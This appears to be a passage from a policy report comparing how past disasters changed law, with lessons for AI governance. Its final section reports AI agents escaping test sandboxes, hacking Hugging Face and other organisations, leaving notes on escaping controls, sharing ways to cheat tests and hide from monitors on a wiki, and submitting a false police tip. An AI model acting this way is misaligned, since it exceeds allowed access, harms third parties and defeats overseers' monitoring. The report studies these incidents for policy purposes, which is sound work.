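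After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn neighbouring countries. Two days later, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected unusually high radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it. Fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany. Soviet officials did not give a full account until late August, at a meeting with the IAEA.

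Two treaties followed within about five months of the Chernobyl explosion. One requires a country to notify others quickly of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries can ask for and give help. The IAEA could move quickly because it already had nuclear experts and lawyers able to draft a treaty, and because the Soviet Union was already a member. Without the IAEA, governments would have had to agree on a venue during the Cold War, just after one side had caused the disaster. By comparison, the treaty banning landmines took 14 months even with an unusually fast procedure, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years to negotiate.

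The treaties addressed the Soviet Union's silence about the Chernobyl explosion. If both had been in force in 1985, Sweden would have heard sooner, but the reactor would still have exploded. Part of the effort to prevent another such accident came from the nuclear industry, which founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. It was modelled on INPO, which the American industry had created after the Three Mile Island accident, seven years before Chernobyl.

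In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale, as Chernobyl had. The IAEA had 25 more years of experience than it had at the time of Chernobyl, and nobody seriously disputed what had happened. Yet its member states adopted only a non-binding action plan that September.

Fukushima led to no new treaty, likely in part because most of the damage fell on Japan. Another likely reason is that the 1986 treaties already covered notification and assistance, so Fukushima did not expose as obvious a gap in international law as Chernobyl had. Any new treaty would have had to deal with how countries build and run their own reactors, which governments are less willing to let others decide. The strongest reactions were national, such as Germany's decision to close its reactors, so a planner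 who looked only for treaties would have missed them.

### COVID-19

The official death count for COVID-19 is more than 7 million, and estimates of total excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million, according to a 2026 study of past crises and their lessons for AI by Chatham House, a London policy institute. If governments reacted in proportion to the harm, the pandemic should have led to the most thorough preventive reform of any event in this section.

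Health officials had two warnings before COVID-19. SARS spread between countries in 2003, and in 2005 governments revised the International Health Regulations, which oblige them to report dangerous outbreaks. After the Ebola outbreak of 2014, experts criticised the World Health Organization (WHO) for declaring an emergency too late and called for better preparation, but no new binding agreement followed. The nuclear industry had built on its reaction to Three Mile Island, but health officials still improvised when COVID-19 arrived, despite having the revised regulations.

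WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 in January 2020. In December 2021 its members agreed to negotiate a treaty, and they adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025. WHO cannot enforce it, the United States stayed out, and governments postponed agreeing on the rules for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens. Chatham House says that the pandemic led to little or no durable international architecture. That is slightly harsh, because the agreement is the first binding global treaty devoted to pandemic preparedness, and governments had also revised the international health regulations in 2024. Still, the treaty took more than three years to negotiate and is weak for a response to a disaster on that scale.

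Scientists cooperated much better than governments did. They shared genetic data quickly and developed vaccines in record time, but rich countries bought the first doses for themselves. The dispute over whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory badly damaged relations between the United States and China, and it left governments without an agreed cause to legislate against. The two origins would call for different laws, since a ban on risky experiments would do little about infected animals at a market and closing markets would do little to make laboratories safer.

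### The cases side by side

Each lag below is the time from the event to the adoption of the main response, which may not have any practical effect until some time later.

| Event | Lag | Attribution | Cross-border harm | Prepared solution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide poisonings, 1937 | Eight or nine months | Clear: one product, one solvent | None of note | A general bill from 1933, but no check on new drugs | Binding national law |
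| Three Mile Island, 1979 | About nine months | Clear | None | Earlier studies of the regulator's faults | Changes at the regulator, an industry inspection body, no treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Two years | Clear by 1987, after a decade of dispute | Worldwide | Negotiating framework, substitutes for CFCs | Binding treaty, later tightened |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About five months | Clear, despite Soviet secrecy | Much of Europe | An agency able to draft treaties, INPO as a model | Two binding treaties, a worldwide operators' association |
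| Fukushima, 2011 | About six months | Clear | Limited | The same agency, with the 1986 treaties in force | Non-binding plan |
| COVID-19, 2019 onwards | More than five years | Virus identified, origin disputed | Worldwide | Health regulations, but a weak WHO | Binding agreement without enforcement |

The amount of harm explains very little of the differences between these policy responses. An accident with no detectable health effects changed American nuclear regulation within a year, while a pandemic that killed millions led to the slowest response in the table.

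The three quickest binding or institutional responses were also narrow. Congress had to agree only on one section about new drugs, the power companies on a body to inspect them, and governments in 1986 on a duty to warn and a way to help. The Pandemic Agreement tried to cover preparedness, vaccines, money and pathogens together. Negotiators might therefore finish an AI treaty much sooner if they began with a duty to report accidents, although that duty would not change the most dangerous systems.

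### Which conditions matter

An international agreement seems more likely after a crisis when five conditions hold: (1) an institution with technical expertise and the standing to bring governments together already exists, (2) the cause is clear, (3) the harm crosses borders, (4) the interests of the main governments and industries align, and (5) a workable solution is available, such as a treaty text or a substitute for a chemical. The ozone case meets all five and Chernobyl meets nearly all of them, but these cases don't test the list, because anyone drawing it up would start from those two successes.

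Chatham House drew a similar list from three other crises, including COVID-19. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and emergency powers to respond. Lasting reforms followed, including new rules on how much capital banks must hold. Regulators also began to score the largest banks. A score above a set threshold automatically brings closer supervision and higher capital requirements, so the rules contain a small reaction function. Poorer countries had little say in any of this, although the crisis and the new rules affected them too.

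The WannaCry attack of May 2017 was much smaller. The malicious software locked computers and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 machines in about 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped it that evening by buying a web domain. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but very little changed internationally, because no international body had the authority or a prepared procedure to act.

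According to Chatham House, four factors decide whether a crisis leads to effective governance: how people frame the event, whether somebody has concentrated and legitimate authority, whether institutions exist to carry out decisions, and whether the main actors' incentives align. It adds that crises are most likely to have lasting results when the problem is clear and undeniable, the harm falls equally on all major powers, people already accept the authority of technical experts in the affected field, and that field already has international coordinating bodies.

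Fukushima is a useful test because it resembles Chernobyl so closely. Of the five conditions, it had the institution and the clear cause but little cross-border harm, so a forecaster using them would have expected roughly the weak result that followed. The four traits predict less well. Fukushima and Chernobyl both have all of them except equal harm, since Chernobyl contaminated Europe but did the United States almost no damage, yet the two accidents had different results. Chatham House's own examples also include the September 11 attacks, which hit one country and still led to wide changes in international law and financial monitoring, so equal harm may help but evidently isn't necessary.

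COVID-19 is harder to score. The harm crossed every border, and WHO was over 70 years old, with regulations that governments had revised to deal with such outbreaks. A forecaster in 2019 would probably have counted a strong institution as present, but Chatham House counts it as missing because WHO was already weak and had no means of enforcement. Scientists identified the virus within weeks, but its origin was disputed, so the cause was only partly clear. The pandemic meets between one and four of the five conditions, depending on how generously analysts apply them. If analysts decide what counts as a strong institution after seeing whether it worked, the list will be useless for prediction because it will fit every case.

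The table's six cases are also too few to show which condition matters most, since five conditions that are each either met or not met can combine in 32 ways. Even Chernobyl and Fukushima, the closest pair, differ in how far the harm spread, whether the government hid the accident, whether treaties already existed and whether the Cold War was under way. Any of these could explain the different results.

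An AI accident would probably meet few of the conditions on either list. No international body has both deep expertise in AI and the standing that the IAEA had in 1986. If an AI system brought down a financial market, investigators might argue for months over whether to blame the model, the company that deployed it or an attacker. The major powers also see each other as rivals in AI, much as they did with vaccines. A planner who adopted the five conditions would therefore give low odds to a treaty soon after an accident, unless the missing institutions already existed.

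National rules require much less than international ones. The sulfanilamide poisonings and Three Mile Island did no harm abroad, but both led to lasting changes at home within about a year, and those changes needed no foreign government's consent. A reaction function for AI should therefore give separate probabilities for national and international rules. An accident might make a national rule quite likely while leaving the probability of an international one close to zero.

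### The accidents that changed nothing

All of these cases are famous, and some are famous because a law followed. Few people other than historians of medicine would remember a Tennessee drug company's poisonous solvent if Congress had not passed an act the next year. If a similar poisoning had led to no new law, it would be hard to find.

*Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) quotes Carpenter and Sin's remark that the belief in crisis-driven regulation is so widespread that it "remains virtually unexamined" in empirical and historical work. The paper's own cases are oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes after which some regulatory change typically did follow. That selection is reasonable for studying how regulation changes after a crisis, but it can't show how often regulation changes. Even among such cases, the summary of *Policy Shock*, the book in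 which the paper appears as a chapter, describes responses ranging from stricter standards to cosmetic measures that hide inaction.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 200 serious industrial accidents in fifty years, and 20 of them lead to a significant law. Historians write about 18 of those 20 and 12 of the other 180, mostly because those 12 did enormous damage. Someone who reads all 30 histories will find that a significant law followed 60 percent of the accidents, when the true figure is 10 percent.

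The same selection distorts the search for the conditions that lead to reform. The sulfanilamide poisonings are remembered largely because of the law that followed, while COVID-19 would be remembered whatever governments had done. Comparing successes with failures may therefore mean comparing moderate accidents with huge ones. Huge disasters probably bring more quarrels over blame and more pressure on institutions simply because of their size, so an analyst could mistake the effects of size for the reasons reform failed.

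Balleisen and colleagues mention that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have changed little. They also mention the Acid Rain Program of 1990, a major environmental reform with no crisis before it. Cases like this program matter because regulation would sometimes have changed even without a disaster. If Cavers was right that Congress would have passed some food and drug law anyway, then the poisonings caused only the section on new drugs and perhaps the date of the act.

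To find out how often accidents change the law, a researcher would have to choose the accidents without knowing what followed them, for instance by taking every accident above a certain number of deaths. The researcher would then have to check what legislators did after each one and in comparable years without such an accident.

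## Statistical studies of how often disasters change law and what the new rules cost

### How often policy changes

The database EM-DAT lists natural disasters whether or not any reform followed. It covers floods, storms, earthquakes, epidemics and similar events that killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led a government to declare an emergency or ask for international help. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) used 10,976 of these events to study whether disasters had changed policy in 85 countries.

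Nohrstedt and colleagues measured policy with scores that governments gave themselves under a United Nations agreement on reducing disaster risk. Each government rated its progress on 22 tasks, from 1 for minor achievement to 5 for comprehensive achievement. The researchers compared each country's disasters in 2007–2011 with its own long-run average, then checked whether countries that had suffered more than usual raised their scores more in 2011–2015.

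They found that these countries did not, and that the correlation was very weak and slightly negative whether they measured the number of disasters, deaths, people affected or money lost. The country's wealth, the kind of disaster and whether the long-run average covered ten years or forty made little difference.

Of the 85 countries, 63 reported better scores in the second period, so a historian who studied only the countries with severe disasters would probably have found reforms in most of them and might have credited the disasters. Swaziland improved the most, after a period in which disasters had affected fewer of its people than usual.

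Individual countries still differed a great deal. Chile and Japan both lost far more money to disasters than usual. Chile's average score then rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase in the study, while Japan's did not change, although its disasters included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami.

Japan's zero also shows a weakness in the measure. Within 14 months of the tsunami, Japan had stopped every nuclear reactor in the country, a major policy change that the scores did not reflect. The scores would also miss most reforms by cities and regions, and officials may have rated their own governments too favorably. Nohrstedt and colleagues checked the scores of only two countries in detail, Swaziland and Chile.

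The finding is therefore only that an unusually bad few years did not, on average, speed up work that governments had already agreed to do. One catastrophe might still have had a large effect that a four-year average hides.

### Which side gains

An average near zero can also mean that governments react strongly in opposite directions. American gun laws are a good place to look for this, because state legislatures write most of them and the two main parties want different laws.

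Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from 1990 to 2014 across all fifty states. They counted 169 mass shootings, defined as shootings unconnected with gangs or other crime that killed at least four people other than the attacker, at least three of whom were neither related to nor romantically involved with the attacker.

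Luca and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a state after a shooting with the change over the same period in states that had none. This works only if shootings happen more or less at random. Of the 32 economic, demographic and policy variables they tested, only unemployment predicted where shootings would occur.

In one study, a mass shooting led to about 15 percent more gun bills the following year in the state where it happened, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. The standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly 1 to 32 percent, so the increase is probably real but its size is very uncertain. By the study's rough estimate, it would take about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides to produce as many new bills as one death in a mass shooting.

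Most bills fail, however. The number of gun laws that states passed rose by about 9 percent, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no change. A planner who counts bills would therefore tend to overestimate the policy reaction to an AI incident.

The laws that did pass often made guns easier to get or carry. In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Where Democrats controlled it, Luca and colleagues found no significant change in either direction. The study therefore gives good evidence that Republicans move the law their own way after a shooting, but not that Democrats do, although people sometimes summarise it as showing both.

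After the shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, Florida allowed teachers to carry guns in schools. A Republican legislator explained that armed good people could stop bad ones, and the Republican reaction makes sense if one accepts that reasoning. A supporter of gun control would draw the opposite conclusion from the same deaths.

Organisation probably mattered too. Gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association, and their supporters were less likely to write letters or give money. This fits Birkland's view that groups compete over what an event means. It also suggests that the result could change. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected advocates of stricter laws to be better informed and ready with specific policies after later shootings.

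The evidence on whether these laws tightened or loosened restrictions is incomplete. Luca and colleagues hired people to read summaries of the laws and judge which each one did, without telling them the state or the party in power. Two readers agreed only 52 percent of the time, and after removing neutral and unclear laws, the researchers could use 37 percent of the total. After shootings that killed ten or more people, laws tightening restrictions increased under both parties, which might mean that a bad enough event overcomes the usual partisan division. But that result rests on 11 cases, each covering one state in one year.

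The method also misses any effect a shooting has on the whole country, since it compares states with each other. If a massacre in Connecticut prompted every state to change its laws equally, the estimated effect would be zero.

After a disaster, lawmakers usually cannot act until their next session, and some American state legislatures meet only every other year. This sets a minimum delay that public anger can do little to shorten.

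### When a reaction costs more than it saves

Economists who study policy misfires have mostly looked at cost, because they can measure it. They need to estimate what would have happened without the rule, what the rule cost and how much harm it prevented. The prevented harm is usually the hardest to estimate, because it consists of accidents that never happened.

Japan shows how easily this comparison can go wrong. When its reactors stopped after the Fukushima accident, power companies burned more imported coal, gas and oil, and electricity prices rose. Prices generally rose more in regions that had depended heavily on nuclear power than in regions that had barely used it. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, used those differences to study 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014.

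Neidell and colleagues found that in 21 Japanese cities, a 10 percent rise in price led households to use about 3 percent less electricity two months later. Most homes in these cities use electricity for heating, and freezing weather killed more people where prices had gone up. They estimate that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in the cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28 percent of Japan's population, so the national figure would be more than 4,500 if everyone else reacted the same way.

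They compare this with a projected 130 deaths from the accident's radiation. In a brief on an earlier version of the study, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, the same economists also counted an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. Including those raises the accident's toll to 1,362, slightly more than the shutdown deaths they measured directly. The claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident then depends on extending their estimate to the rest of the country. It isn't obvious that the evacuation deaths should all be attributed to the accident, because they also resulted from the government's reaction to it.

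More fundamentally, the harm from closing reactors in 2012 should be compared with the harm from future accidents that the shutdown might have prevented, because it could not save anyone from the 2011 accident. Those accidents could have been much worse than Fukushima or might never have happened. Neidell and colleagues found a serious harm that few people had considered, but they did not establish that the shutdown was a mistake.

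*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, weighs those costs against the risk of future accidents. Germany's reaction to Fukushima was partly a return to an old policy. According to a 2020 version of the paper, an earlier government of Social Democrats and Greens had planned to close every reactor by 2022, but Angela Merkel's government then extended the lives of the newest ones into the 2030s. About 250,000 people protested after Fukushima. Merkel's government quickly took eight older reactors offline, and by May 2011 it had decided to close them for good and the rest by 2022. This fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window, in which an event creates an opportunity to adopt a proposal that already exists.

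To estimate the cost of closing Germany's reactors, the economists trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from German power plants. The model predicted how much electricity each plant would have produced if the reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) reports that this remained true through 2019, even allowing for faster investment in renewables. The social cost was between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because coal smoke shortens people's lives.

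If a major reactor accident in Germany cost €300 billion, a round figure used here for illustration, the closures would be worth their price only if such an accident would otherwise happen once every 38 to 100 years. By 2011, the several hundred reactors worldwide had had two accidents with the highest severity rating. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to considerably overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. This is much better evidence that the policy misfired than a comparison with past deaths.

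The cost is still an estimate, and the 2020 version put it at $12 billion a year. The calculation also assumes that the reactors would otherwise have stayed open. If a later government had reversed Merkel's extension anyway, some of the cost would have come from the old plan rather than the reaction to Fukushima.

In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of German voters supported the nuclear phase-out. Deschenes suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, especially if they remember Chernobyl, while nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular coal plant. A policy that backfires may therefore last a long time if its victims are hard to identify.

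### Travellers and baggage after September 11

People also change their behavior after disasters without any new law. After September 11, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead, which is far more dangerous for the same distance. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, compared fatal road accidents over the next twelve months with the average for 1996 to 2000. Every month was above the average, and most months were above the highest figure from the previous five years. He estimates that 1,595 people died because they or others had switched to driving, about six times the 256 passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

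Gigerenzer's other data support this explanation. Traffic grew most on rural interstate highways, where people drive long distances. In the last three months of 2001, it was 5.2 percent higher there than a year earlier, compared with year-on-year growth of about 1 percent before the attacks. The increases in traffic and deaths both ended after about a year.

The size of the effect is less certain. Gigerenzer counts 317 extra fatal crashes in total for October to December 2001. After allowing for weather, road conditions and long-term trends, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, estimate 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 altogether. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* raises the worry that Gigerenzer's original estimate involves the ecological fallacy of drawing conclusions about individuals from totals. National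 figures can show that flying fell while road deaths rose, but not that the people who stopped flying were the ones in the crashes.

How much indirect harm a frightening event does depends heavily on what people can do instead of the activity they fear. After bombs killed about 200 people on trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they did not drive more, and road deaths fell. Gigerenzer suggests that Spain's weaker car culture, good public transport and long experience of terrorism may explain this. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) found that people used the London Underground less after the 2005 bombings.

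A law can push travellers in the same direction as fear. In November 2001, ten weeks after the attacks, President Bush signed an act that required airports to screen all checked bags by the end of 2002, up from about 5 percent. In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) could separate the effect of screening from the effect of fear because airports began screening on different dates and passengers changing planes were exempt.

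Baggage screening reduced the number of passengers starting their journeys by about 6 percent, and by 9 percent at the fifty busiest airports. The number of connecting passengers on the same flights did not fall. The decline was larger on short trips, where driving is a realistic alternative, and Blalock and colleagues roughly estimate that more than 100 people died on the roads because travelers drove instead. The act that required baggage screening also replaced private passenger screeners with federal employees, which had almost no effect on how many people flew. Judging each provision separately is therefore more informative than judging the act as a whole.

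Screening may have been justified even if it led to a hundred deaths. If it prevented a single bombing of a plane with 150 people on board, it saved more lives than were lost, but nobody knows whether it did. Either way, a better design would have done less harm. By the end of 2003, seven airports had built the scanners into their baggage systems, so passengers handed over their bags at the counter and lost no time. *How Much Is Enough?* (Shirley, Kennedy and colleagues, 2004) calculated how to screen all bags at the lowest total cost, including the time passengers spent in queues, but it came out a year after the deadline.

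### A rushed law ten years later

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the usual example of a law that Congress passed too quickly. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and the telephone company WorldCom admitted a huge accounting fraud in June 2002. The House passed the final version of the act by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0, and President Bush signed it five weeks after WorldCom's admission.

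In 2005 Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, called the Sarbanes-Oxley Act "quack corporate governance". She compared the act's main provisions with research available when Congress voted. One provision required the committee overseeing a company's audit to consist entirely of independent directors. Another stopped accounting firms from selling many consulting services to companies they audited. Most studies had found that measures like these did little or nothing to improve companies' performance or the quality of their audits. Romano argued that Congress ignored this research and adopted ideas reformers had promoted well before Enron failed. She wanted the provisions to be optional, and later proposed that laws passed in a crisis should expire unless Congress renews them.

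John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2014. They found that complying with the act had been expensive, especially for small companies, but the cost had fallen over time, partly because regulators changed how they applied it. Companies' accounts seemed to have become more reliable, but the research could not establish whether the act was the reason or whether its benefits exceeded its costs.

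This does little to undermine Romano's account of a hurried Congress, but it weakens the inference that a rushed law will fail. A badly prepared law can improve if regulators are free to adjust it. The review also gives little reason to expect quick lessons from a reaction to an AI accident. After more than a decade, researchers still couldn't say whether the best-known rushed law in American finance had failed, even though listed companies publish accounts every quarter.

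These studies also can't be used to estimate how often reactions misfire. Economists chose the German phase-out and baggage screening at least partly because they suspected large hidden costs, and rules that worked as intended are less attractive subjects. A planner who used the share of misfires in this literature as the probability of a misfire would be far too pessimistic.

### What carries over to AI

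The most useful habit to borrow is to start with what would have happened without the incident. Suppose, using invented figures, that a legislature has a 30 percent chance of passing an AI safety law in an ordinary year and a 36 percent chance in a year after a serious incident. In five out of six cases where it passes a law after an incident, it would have passed one anyway, even though newspapers will say the incident caused the law. Nohrstedt and colleagues give good reason to start with a small difference between the two probabilities and to raise it only for incidents with unusual features.

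Nohrstedt and colleagues found that countries with low initial scores were no more likely than others to improve after disasters. This is some evidence against the idea that AI incidents will lead to new law more often than floods do because AI has few existing rules. People may still learn more from an AI incident than from a flood, since AI is less familiar.

As in the gun study, new laws after an AI incident could loosen rules as well as tighten them. After a cyberattack by an AI agent, one legislature might require tests before release, while another might exempt defensive AI from existing rules so that hospitals and banks can protect themselves sooner. If an incident has a 40 percent chance of producing a major law, and 60 percent of such laws tighten the rules while the rest loosen them, the chance of tighter rules is 24 percent and the chance of looser ones is 16 percent. A safety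 plan that used only the 40 percent figure would greatly overestimate how much new laws would help. The direction may also be harder to predict for AI than for guns. In American gun politics, a forecaster could guess it from the party in power, but neither party's position on AI was as settled by 2026.

The sizes of these effects don't belong in a forecast about AI, because they depend on the particulars of each case. The 15 percent increase in gun bills comes from a field in which states introduce about 800 bills a year and lobbies have fought for decades. The cost of Germany's phase-out depends on German coal plants, and the deaths in Japan depend on how people heat their homes. But a forecast about AI should consider what people will use in place of whatever a new rule forbids. If a government restricts the best-tested AI systems after an accident, and companies switch to cheaper models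 with weaker safeguards, the rule could cause more accidents than it prevents.

For the most serious AI risks, it may be impossible to settle whether a rule costs more than it saves. For example, a testing requirement that costs $10 billion a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe causing $100 trillion in damage would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of that catastrophe by one in 10,000. Someone who thinks the chance is only one in 100,000 would conclude that the requirement costs more than it saves even if it worked perfectly, while someone who thinks the chance is one in 100 would find it well worth the cost even if it removed only a twentieth of the risk.

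## AI incidents from 2022 to 2026 and why only some drew attention

Official attention to AI events between 2022 and 2026 depended little on how much harm they caused. The launch of a free chatbot injured nobody but led to summits and new government institutes, while the theft of hundreds of millions of Mexican government records drew almost no attention in Washington. The events can be compared by what people could see, who told them about it, who suffered and what officials did next.

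### A chatbot anyone could try

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Researchers had used similar language models for two years, but few people outside the field had talked to one, so the release was a capability surprise. It was unusually visible because ministers who doubted the news reports could try ChatGPT themselves, for example by asking it to draft a speech.

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced models. The EU's AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it in 2021, mostly regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, and the final law of 2024 kept a version of them.

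ChatGPT caused only part of this reaction. EU governments were discussing general-purpose AI before the chatbot's release, and six days after it they agreed on a text that covered such AI, too soon for ChatGPT to have inspired it. The summit also followed the release of GPT-4, a stronger model, and public warnings from prominent researchers. The AI Act resembles the American drug law of 1938 in that each was already under consideration when an event strengthened one part of it. Some of the reaction did not last. The Trump administration rescinded a 2023 order that had required leading AI companies to share safety test results with the government (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*).

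### Warnings before July 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations, according to the Digital Spirits essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?*. Anthropic caught the group with automated classifiers and investigators who also used Claude, according to CyberScoop. The story reached front pages, but the subject had largely disappeared by the new year. The largest response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

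Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities. The AI systems did about three quarters of the work. The stolen records included information about victims of domestic violence, and the attacker took control of the Jalisco state government's computer infrastructure. Claude also did most of the technical work in a breach of a large water utility. The people behind it had shown no interest in the utility's physical equipment, but Claude identified the systems that run that equipment as a valuable target and worked out a possible way in.

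Digital Spirits considers the Mexican breaches the biggest warning up to that point, and wildly under-reported. Anthropic never published a separate report on them, so the details came from lesser-known security firms. However, the essay judges attention mainly by the reaction in Washington, and Mexican officials may have reacted more strongly.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Researchers put it in a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and told it to try to escape. It escaped, messaged the researcher in charge and published details of what it had done, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). Anthropic described the escape deep inside a 244-page system card, the document a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and tests.

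Digital Spirits reasonably counts the escape among the ignored warnings. Officials did little about the evidence that a model could leave its test environment, but they did act on the evidence that Mythos could help attackers. Kahn and Forlini report that the heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA expressed grave concern about what such models could do, and financial regulators worried about attacks on banks. In early June President Trump, whose administration had opposed AI regulation, ordered agencies to strengthen their networks and invited companies to let the government test models before release. Later that week, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on a public version of Mythos, the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw both models for two weeks.

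On 1 July the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, a criminal operation that it considered the first documented case of AI agents carrying out an extortion attack from start to finish. The case drew little attention outside specialist publications.

### The disclosures of July and August 2026

OpenAI's agents broke their restrictions for about two months before the public heard of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, dates the first unauthorised message between agents to 12 May and the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 5 July the company's security staff responded to an outage the agents had caused, but those in charge did not understand that the agents had been communicating with one another. They closed some gaps and let cybersecurity tests resume,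 and by 8 July the agents had escaped again.

Over the next few days, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, looking for answers to their test. They reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but could not identify the system's owner. It also informed the police. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack as one of the first documented cases of its kind.

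OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and staff connected the two events the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The news spread worldwide within a day. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes chief executive Sam Altman calling the hack "a significant security incident".

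Anthropic then began searching 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. It found three incidents by the next day and notified the victims on 27 July. On 30 July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, first in April. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

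In early August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a test in 9 of 43 runs. These actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Two days later, Meta disclosed a case of its own.

OpenAI employees suggested that there had been signs of trouble before the Hugging Face breach. One told *TIME* that "related incidents have been happening for a while", as quoted in CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026). Reuters reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's controls. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, writes in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that developers had long expected such an incident and that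 this was an open secret among them. The remark to *TIME* is weak evidence of how often agents escaped, because it is anonymous and gives no numbers, but OpenAI confirmed in its August account that its staff saw something in May.

### What came out in the autumn

In September Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a little-used German programming wiki. For about two months, the agents used it to share ways to cheat on tests and hide from human monitors. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. Unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) also reports the company's argument that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

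Two days after Nolan's article, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It also changed its explanation of the other three. In July it had called them closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It now concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A legislator who relied on the July explanation to draft a rule in August might have required better test environments and left out the models' behaviour.

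Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) added several less serious cases. For example, Claude got around restrictions on data and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effect to be minimal.

One of these actions nonetheless became national news. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a killing. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, more than two months later. The website had marked the tip as spam and never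 forwarded it. In Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police department responds that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

### Why July drew attention

| Event | What people could see | Who disclosed it | Harm | Official attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | The product itself | OpenAI, by releasing it | None at launch | Summits, safety institutes, additions to the AI Act |
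| Claude Code espionage, November 2025 | A company report | Anthropic | Several successful intrusions | One shared hearing |
| Mexican breaches, December 2025 to February 2026 | Technical reports | Security firms | Hundreds of millions of records stolen | Very little in Washington |
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability, April 2026 | A product announcement | Anthropic | None | A presidential order and export controls |
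| Mythos Preview's escape, April 2026 | A passage in a long document | Anthropic | None | Almost none |
| JadePuffer, July 2026 | A technical report | Sysdig | Extortion | Almost none |
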